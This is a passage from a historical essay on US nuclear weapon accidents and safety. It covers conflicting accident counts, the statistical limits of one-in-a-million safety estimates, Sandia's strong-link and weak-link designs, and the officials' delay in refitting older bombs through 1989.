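Sources disagree about how many accidents the earlier lists contained. Maggelet and Oskins, two independent researchers, give 17 for the 1968 list and 27 for the 1977 list. In its 1981 list, the Department of Defense marked 12 accidents as having been on the 1968 list and named two others that it had since dropped, for a total of 14. Its marks may be incomplete. The Center for Defense Information noticed that a newspaper report on the 1968 list mentioned a bomb falling near Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico in 1956.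 The 1981 list includes a very similar accident there in 1957 but does not mark it.

The disagreement about 1977 probably arose because the Pentagon gave the Damascus explosion the same mark as the 26 Air Force summaries. Anyone who counts the marks gets 27, including one for an accident that happened after 1977.

The Pentagon explained why it dropped two events from the 1968 list. A reported Titan missile fire in Washington State in 1963 turned out to be the accidental firing of a small retrorocket, which damaged neither the missile nor the warhead. In the other event, in Florida in January 1966, the nuclear warhead of a Navy Terrier missile fell about eight feet. The Pentagon reclassified this as a significant incident and wrote that the warhead was dented and "no other damage occurred". But the secret record describes a crack about two inches long in the warhead's detonator and firing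 set. The crack contradicts the public description, though it doesn't show that the warhead was close to exploding.

In other respects the Pentagon was fairly open about its method. Its researchers, working with the Department of Energy, spent December 1980 and January 1981 reviewing all available records and applying the then-current definition to each event. They said the list was complete "to the best of our knowledge". They warned that an early accident might be missing because the services had followed different reporting rules at first, but they thought this unlikely. In January 1982 the Pentagon corrected the location of a Navy crash from Puget Sound to about 100 miles off the Pacific coast.

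Applying the current definition to old events had a large effect. Maggelet and Oskins quote a 1957 version in which "public hazard" included major mechanical damage to a weapon, even without fire, explosion or contamination. The 1981 version has no such provision. This probably explains why several broken bombs are listed as accidents in the secret record but not on the public list. In one case, a crew member who had been on a 22-hour mission reached for the bomb bay door lever, hit the bomb release instead, and dropped a Mark 15. In another, a live Mark 17 fell through the closed doors of an aircraft waiting to take off, and investigators found faulty wiring insulation and a faulty safety switch.

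Some official summaries have been slow to emerge. The Black Vault, a website that collects released documents, asked in 2009 for the Navy's accident summaries from the mid-1970s. In March 2015 it learned that officials would review them for release.

### A burning bomb that did not count

In January 1961, about a week before Goldsboro, an F-100D fighter was on alert at Lakenheath with a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under it. When the pilot started the engine, the fuel tanks under the wings dropped off, ruptured on the runway and caught fire. Schlosser told Drollette that flames engulfed the bomb and that firefighters put them out before its high explosives could detonate. He also said the American and British governments both denied that the fire had happened.

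The secret record has an entry that fits this fire, although it does not name the base. It is listed as Incident 3 in the same quarterly batch that lists Goldsboro as Accident 3. The account is less dramatic than Schlosser's. According to the entry, the bomb was exposed to the heat for about two minutes, and inspectors found no radiation and judged that the bomb had not become hot enough to operate its arming components. They still removed its high-voltage batteries and stored it away from other weapons, apparently as a precaution.

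Schlosser thinks the fire is missing from the public list because it happened overseas. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon listed other overseas accidents and left out their locations. One of them was almost identical. In January 1959, at an unnamed Pacific base, an F-100 dropped its fuel tanks as it started up for a practice alert, and the resulting fire burned for about seven minutes. An entry in the secret record that appears to describe this fire adds that the front of the bomb melted off and some detonators were damaged.

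The bomb in the Pacific could not have produced a nuclear explosion, because its core was nowhere near the aircraft. The Lakenheath bomb was a sealed-pit weapon with its core inside, so that fire might have carried some risk of a nuclear explosion, yet the Pentagon listed only the Pacific fire. It could defend this under its own definition, since the Pacific bomb had burned and the Lakenheath bomb had only been heated. It could also have listed the Lakenheath fire as a "public hazard, actual or implied".

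Schlosser counts 16 accidents on the official list that could not have led to a nuclear detonation, and the Pentagon's summaries support his count. In 16 of the 32 accidents, the core was absent or outside the bomb, or there was no complete weapon. A B-47 that disappeared over the Mediterranean in 1956, for example, was carrying two cores and no bomb. The Pentagon wrote in several of these entries that a nuclear detonation was not possible, and Schlosser gives it some credit for including them. These accidents belong on the list because conventional explosives can also kill people. After a B-29 crashed in California in August 1950, its bomb's explosives detonated while firefighters were at work, and 19 people died in the crash and the explosion.

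The list is a poor record of near misses because its definition of an accident is mostly about what happened to a weapon, such as burning, breaking open or getting lost, and not about how close the weapon came to a nuclear explosion. An event in which several safeguards fail but nothing burns can therefore rank below the loss of a bomb that had no core.

On 23 January 1967, a warning light came on during checks of a B-52 carrying four Mark 28 bombs. Three of the bombs had their ready/safe switches at "ready", although the safing wires and seals were intact. Tests of the assembly that held the bombs found no malfunction. A ready/safe switch had stopped the firing sequence at Goldsboro six years earlier, so this event should have worried a safety engineer more than most of those on the public list, but the agency classed it as an incident. In spring 1960, it had also classed as incidents four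 cases in which Mark 25 warheads arrived, apparently straight from the factory, with their switches in the armed position. It noted that one of the "four major events" needed to fire each warhead had already occurred. An inert test bomb that landed on a tennis court, however, was classed as an accident.

One of Schlosser's examples is weaker than he makes it sound. He told Drollette that in spring 1960 a crew unloaded a fully armed weapon, a rocket-powered version of the Mark 7 bomb, from a Navy plane with the weapon's firing unit charged. The matching entry describes a "Type 3" weapon, a label that elsewhere in the record means a training model. It probably could not have exploded, although the crew could have made the same mistake just as easily with a live one.

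The official accident count has stayed at 32 since 1980. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours before anyone noticed. The incident was not added to the count because nothing burned or leaked.

### Four totals that count different things

Two other totals are widely quoted besides the Pentagon's 32 accidents and the secret record's 1,000 or so events. One comes from Maggelet and Oskins, who apply the 1957 definition and count about 66 American accidents. They list 28 that the Pentagon left out, and also mention four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962 and two test devices that failed to explode and stayed underground in Nevada for years. Together with the official 32, these make 66. The Pentagon may have left out the Thor failures because the launches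 were nuclear tests and its list covered only operational weapons. Secrecy does not explain the omission, because *Time* magazine reported at least two of the failures when they happened.

The largest total comes from a report that Sandia ordered in 1970. According to Nextgov, the report counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in significant accidents or incidents from 1950 to March 1968. One event can add many weapons to this total. A B-58 bomber that slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana in 1964 and caught fire was carrying five weapons. In the summer of 1961, a rainstorm flooded a storage building and submerged an unstated number of Mark 28 warheads.

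| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 1950–1980 | Events that met the 1981 definition of an accident | 32 |
| Maggelet and Oskins | 1945–1989 | Events that met the broader 1957 definition | About 66 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | July 1957–March 1967 | Reported accidents and incidents, including minor ones and those with training weapons | About 1,000 |
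| Sandia's 1970 report | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons involved in significant accidents and incidents | At least 1,200 |

The Pentagon published its definition of an accident, and most of the entries on its list clearly fit it, so Schlosser goes too far in calling the official figure "completely arbitrary". But officials could arrive at a much higher figure in private. The Center for Defense Information cites a *Newsweek* report that President Kennedy heard, around the time of Goldsboro, of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War, including two in which nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles were launched by mistake. The 1981 list has only 21 accidents up to and including Goldsboro, and neither launch is among them.

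### What the weapon designers knew

The military did use its reports of minor events. *DoD nuclear mishaps* (Reese, 1986), a Defense Nuclear Agency teaching text, lists incident reporting and analysis as part of the Pentagon's safety program. Many entries in the secret record end with a remedy, such as a clearer checklist or a new label beside an electrical socket. After the fire that appears to be the one at Lakenheath, the remedies were to keep fire trucks closer and to remove the fuel tanks' ejection cartridges before running an engine.

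These lessons did not reliably reach the people who designed the weapons. Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, and Bill Stevens, the first head of its nuclear safety department, were the laboratory's leading safety engineers during the Cold War. Schlosser told Drollette that neither man had seen the 225-page record until he showed it to them. They had never heard of many of the events in it, and reading it upset them greatly.

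Nextgov reports that the Pentagon had considered hundreds of the incidents too minor to pass on to Sandia's safety officials. In one of them, a Jupiter missile's nose cone fell with its warhead inside after corrosion in a connector set off the explosive bolts that held it on.

Sandia did learn about many damaged or endangered weapons, as its 1970 report shows, and the military routinely returned damaged ones to the Atomic Energy Commission. After a burst pipe flooded a weapon store on an aircraft carrier in 1960, for instance, the commission's contractors inspected the bombs in detail. But engineers were less likely to hear about a mistake that left a weapon undamaged, such as a pulled arming wire or a switch in the wrong position. Reports of such mistakes would have shown them how crews actually handled the weapons and which safeguards failed in ordinary use.

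Designers also lacked some basic facts about how the military used their weapons. Schlosser told Nextgov that in the 1950s the laboratories did not know that crews were taking nuclear weapons out of bunkers and loading them onto aircraft for ground alert. Nobody had asked the designers whether a weapon that was safe in a bunker would also be safe on an aircraft moving down a runway.

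## What the one-in-a-million safety figures rested on

Designers had seen only part of the accident record but still had to estimate how likely an accidental nuclear explosion was. By the 1960s their usual estimate was one in a million. They based it on calculations of component failure, supplemented by judgment, and neither the accident record nor any affordable test program could have confirmed it. Around 1970, Sandia's safety engineers largely stopped defending such numbers and looked for a design whose safety they could defend in another way.

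### The assurances of 1957 to 1959

In 1957 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson called the possibility of a nuclear explosion from an accidental impact or fire "virtually non-existent". In February 1958, after the press reported several crashes of aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission jointly called it "so remote as to be negligible". According to a newspaper story of the time, *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*, they cited 12 years of moving nuclear weapons by many kinds of transport, during which the few accidents had caused no nuclear explosion.

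That record was genuine, but most of it came from weapons whose cores traveled separately. Weaver (2014), a Sandia engineer, notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the early accidents posed no risk of a nuclear detonation for that reason. Sealed-pit weapons had been in production for little more than a year, so the 12-year record was poor evidence of their safety.

The August 1958 briefing at which President Eisenhower heard that the probability "approaches zero" did deal with sealed-pit weapons. The National Security Archive's account of the released papers from that year mentions safety controls and the Joint Chiefs' four mechanisms, but no failure rates. A safety argument based on design can be sound without failure rates, but the Goldsboro accident later undermined this one.

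A secret Sandia safety study from February 1959, apparently written by the physicist Carl Carlson, put the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in 100 million. The estimate left out human error.

A formerly secret military study, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), describes how Sandia made such estimates. Its engineers combined failure statistics for components with an analysis of each weapon's circuit and with "intuitive estimates". No other agency produced comparable figures, so people generally quoted Sandia's as each weapon's probability. Component statistics are decent evidence of how a switch will behave in ordinary storage, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in a burning aircraft.

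The military analysts also objected that figures for random component failure alone gave an unrealistic picture of safety because they left out human error. They estimated that human error posed about ten times the risk of component failure, and admitted that this ratio came from limited knowledge and "educated guesses". If the ratio was right, including human error would change Carlson's one in 100 million to roughly one in ten million. But the analysts also wrote that nobody could yet state the probability of human error even semi-quantitatively.

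The Atomic Energy Commission was more candid about reactors. In 1957 it used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

### How much risk officials would accept

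To decide how low the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be, an Army office in 1955 looked at the major American disasters of the previous 50 years and gave each an equivalent nuclear yield based on its deaths and damage. The office inferred that because the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* reproduces the peacetime limits from the 1957 military study. The Army would accept a one in 100,000 chance of an accidental explosion each year for weapons above ten megatons, one in 125 for weapons of one to ten kilotons, and one in 20 for those below one kiloton.

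Hellman, a Stanford engineer, tried to work out where the numbers had come from. Natural disasters killed roughly 500 Americans a year. If the Army wanted accidental explosions to kill no more than that on average, its limit for the largest weapons implied that a single explosion would kill 50 million people, about a third of the population. He found this ridiculous and suspected sloppy work, but he was guessing at the Army's method and acknowledged that the Army may have assumed the worst case.

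The 1957 study also listed the "assurance" of having no accident, but not the period it covered. Hellman's colleague Richard Duda worked out that the period must be ten years. For the smallest weapons the assurance was only 60 percent, which the military analysts themselves considered too low. They also doubted the comparison with natural disasters, because people who accept a flood as tragic but unavoidable would probably blame "irresponsible" officers and scientists for a nuclear accident.

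They recommended a design goal of less than one in ten million from all causes, "per weapon per stockpile life". The quoted phrase defines what the probability applies to, which many official requirements over the next decade did not.

### A probability without a unit

Stevens quotes a typical requirement from the 1960s that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure not exceed one in a million during storage, transportation, handling and maintenance. Nobody had specified whether this meant per weapon, per type of weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens credits Carl Walske with raising this objection. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link with the Atomic Energy Commission.

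The choice of unit matters a great deal when there are about 10,000 weapons:

- If the figure covers the whole stockpile, the national risk is one in a million.
- If it applies to each weapon, the national risk is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or one in 100.
- If it applies to each weapon in each year, the risk over ten years is nearly one in ten.

The same requirement could therefore describe risks that differed by a factor of almost 100,000. Stevens writes that an estimated risk of one in 100 was clearly unacceptable to anyone in authority. In discussions with Walske, it emerged that Sandia's designers had instead meant one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident. By that definition, the yearly risk depends on how many weapons are involved in accidents, and designers had no reliable count of them.

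Even a figure with a stated unit is easy to misread. The 1957 study proposed limits of one chance in 50,000 over the life of each ready weapon above ten kilotons, and one in 10,000 for each smaller one. Weaver gives the odds for weapons loaded on aircraft as one in five per decade for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb. These appear to be the same limits multiplied by 10,000 weapons, although the study assumed only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready for use. The 100 percent is also wrong as a probability. If each of 10,000 weapons has one chance in 10,000 of exploding, the expected number of explosions is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

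### The Walske criteria

Walske set new limits in a letter of 14 March 1968. They cover the probability of a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components in a bomb or warhead that has received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring and control. That probability must not exceed:

- **one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per weapon lifetime** in normal environments, before launch or, for a bomb, before the prearming signal
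- **one in a million (10⁻⁶) per weapon exposure or accident** in abnormal environments, before the same point
- **one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴)** for a warhead between launch and the final arming signal

A weapon must survive a normal environment and remain reliable, but nobody expects it to work properly after an abnormal one, such as a fire or a crash. In April 1968 Walske added the one-in-a-million limit for one-point safety. According to the panel for the House Armed Services Committee, he required the nuclear design itself to provide this protection, without a separate safing device.

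Stevens applies the first limit to a national stockpile of 10,000 weapons, which gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, over a weapon lifetime. If weapons last ten years, the average life that the 1957 study had assumed, this comes to one in a million per year for the whole stockpile. The National Security Archive gives the same annual figure in its summary of Brodie's 1987 safety review.

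The Archive also applies that annual figure of one in a million to abnormal environments, but this is correct only if about one weapon a year has an accident. The limit there is one in a million for each weapon in an accident. The crashes at Palomares and Thule each involved four bombs. If ten weapons a year were in accidents, the limit would allow an annual risk of one in 100,000.

These limits were much clearer than the old requirements, but they still covered only malfunctioning components. They did not cover a technician arming a weapon by mistake or an officer doing so on purpose. Walske also wrote that, based on informal discussions with laboratory staff, he did not expect the new standards to make weapons development slower or more expensive. The staff apparently thought their designs already met the limits or could easily be made to meet them.

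### What a clean record can prove

By 1968, some U.S. sealed-pit weapons had been in accidents, and none had produced a nuclear explosion. Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* that 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fires without detonating. Standard statistical methods can use this record to estimate an upper limit on the probability that such a weapon would detonate in a fire.

Suppose that each weapon in a fire has the same probability *p* of a nuclear detonation, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 23 survive is (1 − *p*)²³. To find the highest value of *p* that the record leaves reasonably open, set this chance at 5 percent:

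(1 − *p*)²³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12

If the risk were 12 percent per fire, a run of 23 harmless fires would still happen one time in 20. So the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 12 percent. It is consistent with a risk of one in a million, but also with a risk of one in 20.

The same calculation gives the number of clean trials needed for any other limit. When the limit is small, that number is about three divided by the limit.

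| Trials without a detonation | Highest probability per trial they leave open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Most of the roughly 1,000 events in the military's secret record were not severe tests of a complete weapon. Even if all of them had been, they could not have ruled out a risk 3,000 times the Walske limit for accidents. The limit for normal environments is even harder to verify from experience. A stockpile of 10,000 weapons with ten-year lives completes 1,000 weapon lifetimes a year, so confirming that limit would take about three million years without a detonation.

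The calculation also overstates how much evidence the accident record provides, because fires differ and weapons that burn in the same wreck are not independent trials. Any of the 23 weapons that had no core inside could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so it should not count. Weaver reports that Sandia's new safety department, which Stevens headed from 1968, also concluded that there had been too few accidents to support a meaningful probability and that the range of possible accidents was too wide.

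Engineers later met this problem in software for aircraft and other systems where a failure could kill. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates these systems require. A billion hours of running time on one machine is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, offered the rule of thumb that someone who starts with no other information and sees a system run without failing should give it only about even odds of running that long again.

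Engineers can also draw on knowledge other than test results. Nobody tests three million copies of a bridge, because the physics of steel is well understood and designers leave a wide margin. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such knowledge counts. But a modest test can leave an engineer nearly certain of a tiny failure rate only if the engineer was nearly certain of it beforehand. That certainty then rests almost entirely on the other knowledge, which has to be strong enough to withstand examination.

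If two safety devices each fail once in 1,000 accidents, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million accidents. Testing the devices separately takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, instead of three million, but it is hard to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examined the same approach in software, where several teams write separate versions of a program, and found that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. To confirm it by counting, engineers would have to observe how often both versions fail together, which takes the large number of trials that separate testing was meant to avoid.

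### From calculated odds to a physical argument

Stevens had grown tired of calculated odds before his department had produced anything. Sandia's safety advisers were studying elaborate diagrams of possible failures in which the overall probability was often below one in ten billion, although no accident data could have supported such figures. He and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore branch agreed not to assign probabilities in their own safety analyses. Tom Brumleve, also at Livermore, wanted to estimate probabilities from routine tests of stockpile components. Those tests would have provided some data, but they would not have covered crashes and fires.

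A computer experiment convinced Stevens's staff that they could not solve the problem by calculation. They adapted a program to list all the ways a circuit could fail dangerously. In a project they called HOTPOINT, they used it to analyze an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early American weapons, which spared a contractor the security procedures that a real weapon would have required, but even the stove had far too many failure paths to check.

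From 1969 to 1972, Sandia's engineers heated the plastics that insulated and encased weapon circuits. Every encasing material they tested charred under some combination of temperature and time, and the char conducted electricity between circuits that were supposed to be separate. A circuit diagram was therefore little help in predicting how a burned weapon would behave. The finding affected the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. The factory had completed about five W72s when Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production and recall them, and engineers added fuses. Weaver writes that the safety department kept a "burned board room" of ruined hardware to show to managers and Pentagon visitors.

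The department did not wait for the full results of these tests. By mid-1969 its engineers had changed the question. Instead of asking how a weapon would behave in a fire, they asked whether it would behave as they had predicted beforehand. They needed a design simple enough to predict. The result, which Sandia calls enhanced nuclear detonation safety, depends on three principles:

- **Isolation.** A barrier encloses the parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate and keeps stray electricity away from them. The space inside is the exclusion region.
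- **Incompatibility.** The arming signal has to pass through the barrier, so a special switch called a strong link guards each opening. It closes only for a complex pattern that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The steady 28 volts that could turn the ready/safe switch at Goldsboro would not operate it. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
- **Inoperability.** A hot enough fire will breach any barrier. Designers therefore make some part that the weapon cannot fire without, such as a capacitor, fail permanently under less stress than the barrier and strong links can take. This part is the weak link.

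In a fuel fire, the capacitor should reach its failure temperature while the barrier and the strong links are still intact. If the fire later melts an opening in the barrier and current gets in, the firing circuit will already have stopped working. Reese notes that designers package the strong and weak links together so that both are exposed to the same conditions.

Skeptics can challenge this argument in ways they could not challenge "one in a million". They can ask what happens if the fire heats one side of the weapon first, or if a crash crushes the strong link before anything gets hot, and engineers can test the parts in a furnace or a press to find out. Stevens wanted to show skeptics the hardware, state in advance how it should behave, and invite them to challenge it. In practice, those skeptics needed security clearances. An outsider can follow the general argument from published descriptions,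 but needs secret drawings and test results to check whether a particular weapon fits it.

### What the physical argument still assumes

The new system entered the stockpile in 1977 with the B61-5 bomb. In a paper posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Ray Kidder wrote that the system cut the chance of an accident firing the detonators electrically to less than one in a million. The panel for the House Armed Services Committee traced this figure to analyses and tests, which gave confidence that one strong link would hold in all but one in 1,000 cases over a very broad range of accidents. The Walske limit therefore required two strong links. An operator's code closes one, and the motion of a proper flight closes the other.

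This is the multiplication that Butler and Finelli distrusted, although it is better justified for hardware than for software. The two strong links respond to different signals, and engineers can examine the physical ways in which one event might defeat both. But if each link fails in one accident in 1,000, and one in 100 of those failures comes from a cause that defeats both links, the combined risk is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. Weaver acknowledges that the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and that independence gets harder to achieve as designs become more complex. Yet he also writes that a properly built system meets the Walske limits "regardless of the accident type encountered", which is a stronger claim than that condition allows.

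The argument also depends on the weak link always failing first. Engineers can test this for the accidents they think of, at the temperatures and speeds they choose. Weaver himself warns that accidents designers had considered infeasible may happen, and that inspectors may find manufacturing flaws in weapons already in service. Such an accident or flaw could keep the weak link from failing first.

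A perfect electrical system would not make a weapon one-point safe, because a crash can set off the explosives directly. To assess one-point safety, designers relied heavily on computer models, and in the late 1980s faster machines let them replace two-dimensional models with three-dimensional ones. The panel reported that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously believed. The panel saw "nothing magic" about one in a million and thought that being confident of meeting a limit mattered more than the limit itself. It also thought that in any dispute the burden should be on showing that a weapon was safe.

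### Why nobody could say how unsafe the older weapons were

Most weapons in the stockpile of the mid-1970s had none of these features. Experts who formally reviewed stockpile safety could not predict the point at which an abnormal environment would cause a nuclear detonation. According to the National Security Archive, Brodie wrote that they could not even show analytically "how 'unsafe' a weapon was".

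Sandia's earlier experiments help explain this. An older weapon had no part that would reliably fail first and disable the rest. In a fire, its circuit boards could char and its wires could touch in more combinations than anyone could list, and what happened next might depend on which short circuit came first. The weapon might almost always have ended up harmless, but engineers could not calculate the probability of that without a predictable sequence of failures, and there had been too few accidents to measure it.

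If the experts could not show that the weapons were safe, officials might have had to replace the whole stockpile. Sandia's engineers wanted officials at least to refit or retire the worst designs. Senior officials instead reasoned that they could commission more studies and wait for better weapons, because no weapon had detonated by accident. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had cited the same record in February 1958. It had since grown longer, but it still could not rule out risks thousands of times higher than the Walske limit for accidents.

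## Why cleared overseers took sixteen years to act on known defects

The engineers who wanted to refit or retire the older weapons first had to persuade their own laboratory. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of that year, he had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a high safety risk, because many sat on planes kept fueled and ready to take off at short notice. He proposed fitting four types of older bomb with Sandia's new strong links and weak links, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

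Sandia's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974. Stevens describes reactions ranging from indifference to direct opposition, but does not record anyone arguing that the bombs were safe. Two vice presidents argued that a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research.

In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons program. The commission would have done the refitting, but the armed services held the bombs and would have had to give them up for the work. Graves and his staff listened and took no action.

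### The Fowler letter

Fowler then put the warning in a letter dated 15 November 1974. He asked the government to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next ten years and to replace four more with new designs. In the meantime, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to hear about the risks of keeping these weapons on alert aircraft, and the commission to recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

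After that, no official who had seen the letter could claim ignorance if there was an accident. But an official who passed it up the chain would have to defend the alert force to the Secretary, and acting on it would mean taking weapons away from the Air Force. Officials chose a study instead, probably because it avoided both problems. Stevens calls the response "mostly delaying actions".

Graves and Donald Cotter both came to Sandia to see the burned circuit boards. Cotter had worked at Sandia and was now the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. Stevens writes that they "reacted so angrily to the briefing that their comments defied reason". He doesn't quote the comments, so readers can't tell whether either man had a point. The National Security Archive thinks they took the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile.

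The briefing did influence the B77, the only new bomb then in development. Richard Brodie, the Air Force colonel who served as Cotter's executive secretary, soon made insensitive high explosive mandatory for it. This was easier than improving existing bombs because it didn't require removing any from aircraft.

The main official reply to Fowler was a joint safety study of the whole stockpile, which the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee chartered in May 1975. Each service and the civilian weapons agency supplied a team. Stevens, who rarely praised the Pentagon, called the technical work remarkably good. Two Sandia engineers devised a common scale that ranked possible accidents by severity and likelihood, so from then on officials could see which weapons needed attention first.

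The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study of the stockpile at about the same time. A Sandia engineer worked on it full time by invitation, but neither Sandia nor its parent agency received the results.

### Accepted in principle

Brodie retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia, where in late 1977 he turned the joint study into a timetable of refits, replacements and retirements that the weapons factories could meet. The Department of Energy sent the plan to the Pentagon in September 1978. By March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed the plan's goal in principle, but it accepted only two of the proposed refit programs, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to exclude another seventeen. It preferred to replace old weapons, and would allow refits only if they did not interfere with making new ones.

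This policy had a reasonable basis, since money spent on a bomb that is about to be retired is largely wasted. But old weapons stay in service when their replacements are late. In 1990 the Drell panel, an expert group chaired by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee that many outdated weapons were still in the stockpile because the services were waiting for new ones.

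Even a new bomb could lose some of its protection once it was in service. The B61-5 had Sandia's new safety system, but the aging F-4 fighter could not send it the proper signals after takeoff, so the Air Force had Sandia add a switch that could bypass one of the bomb's two safety components. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there for the whole alert.

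Sandia objected in December 1977, pointing out that stray voltages in F-4s had operated a bomb safety component once in the previous four years. The objection offended the Department of Energy's military applications office, which told Sandia to send future comments to a regional office. A review team later recommended approving the rules. Sandia's member of the team thought crews could wait until just before takeoff to set the switch, but the laboratory dropped the matter, partly because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear role.

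Congress could have paid for the refits, and at least one of its committees knew about them. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget included no money for the program. He hoped the 1982 budget would. Members had no obvious reason to press for the money, because their voters did not know the problem existed.

That September, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with nuclear weapons aboard, in the same week as the missile explosion at Damascus, Arkansas. The Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, had heard Sandia's briefing in June and attended another the following January. Stevens credits Leaf's interest with bringing better firefighting to bomber bases and safer procedures for starting the engines of alert B-52s, neither of which required changes to the weapons.

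Leaf also asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's central claim that nobody could predict how an older weapon would behave in a severe accident. Smith thought its behavior was fairly predictable because a damaged weapon would have so many short circuits that power could not reach the parts that mattered, and it would become a dud. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve" and answers it mainly with scorn, though it is the most serious technical objection in his history. Sandia's earlier finding that charred plastic conducts electricity is a better answer. It doesn't prove Smith wrong about most accidents, but it gives reason to doubt that every damaged weapon would become a dud.

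Stevens estimated that by mid-1985 Sandia had given about 245 safety briefings and that about 800 people from outside the laboratory had heard them. These outsiders included several civilian heads of the armed services. By 1990 the total audience, most of it inside Sandia, had reached about 5,000.

### Two reviews and a report to the President

In 1985 President Reagan appointed a group under his former national security adviser, William Clark, to review how the government managed its nuclear weapons program. The group mainly considered whether the Pentagon should take over the program from the Department of Energy, but it also looked at safety. It noted that in 1973 engineers had identified the technical means to improve the stockpile, and called it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons".

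The Clark group, which could only make recommendations, asked for a senior council to oversee weapons and a presidential directive confirming that the Departments of Defense and Energy were both responsible for safety. Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council, with two members from Defense and one from Energy. But for more than three years, only acting officials held the Energy post that came with a council seat. Reagan did not issue the directive in the form the group wanted, although a 1988 directive restated that the departments shared responsibility.

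By then the argument had narrowed to one weapon, the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile that B-52s carried on alert. Its W69 warhead had neither the new electrical safety system nor insensitive explosive. Engineers worried about a fire during engine-start drills, and about another aircraft crashing into a row of loaded bombers parked near a runway. Either accident could scatter plutonium, and nobody could rule out a nuclear explosion.

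In February 1988 Peurifoy invited Troy Wade, the acting head of the Department of Energy's weapons programs, to bring the new council to Sandia for a briefing. He got no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, who agreed it was serious and said someone should have told both cabinet secretaries. Salgado said Wade was the right person to handle it. Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, who held Cotter's old job at the Pentagon, in what Stevens describes as "evasive actions".

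Later that year, Gordon Moe, a consultant and former Sandia employee, led a review of how the Department of Energy managed weapon safety. The SRAM-A became his main example. He found that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would stay unacceptably high until officials resolved the outstanding issues. His panel wanted a safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council, chaired by the Department of Energy, and both secretaries kept fully informed. The committee took more than a year to set up.

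Sandia's president, Welber, was cautious too. In early 1989, in one of his last acts in office, he signed a letter about the remaining safety problems. His staff had addressed it to the under secretary, but he softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, to protect Sandia's relationship with the office directly above it. Wade didn't answer.

The Clark and Moe reviews were less independent of Sandia than they looked. Peurifoy worked for the Clark group's secretariat and was technical adviser to the Moe panel. Stevens drafted background papers for both, and the Clark group relied on a case study by Brodie. The two reviews therefore show that Sandia's case persuaded senior outsiders with access to the secrets, but they do not independently confirm the technical facts.

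The President was the only reader who could overrule everyone else, and he was supposed to receive an annual report on nuclear weapon safety. When Nixon requested the report in 1970, he asked for little more than a list of the safety rules in force. In 1976 Stevens got 23 days to comment on a draft. He rewrote the summary to describe the laboratories' safety work, and the final version used his text word for word. The laboratory could therefore reach the President through the report, as long as the staff officers who assembled it left the laboratory's contribution in.

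In March 1989 Peurifoy asked Sandia's lawyers whether the laboratory had adequately warned the government over the years. They concluded that it had, citing in particular the annual report as a special effort to reach senior officials. When Sandia's staff tried to include the SRAM-A in the next edition that year, they met what Stevens calls "a wall of resistance" from junior officers working for Barker and in the Department of Energy. The *Washington Post* later reported that Pentagon objections had delayed the report by more than three months.

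### How the dispute became public

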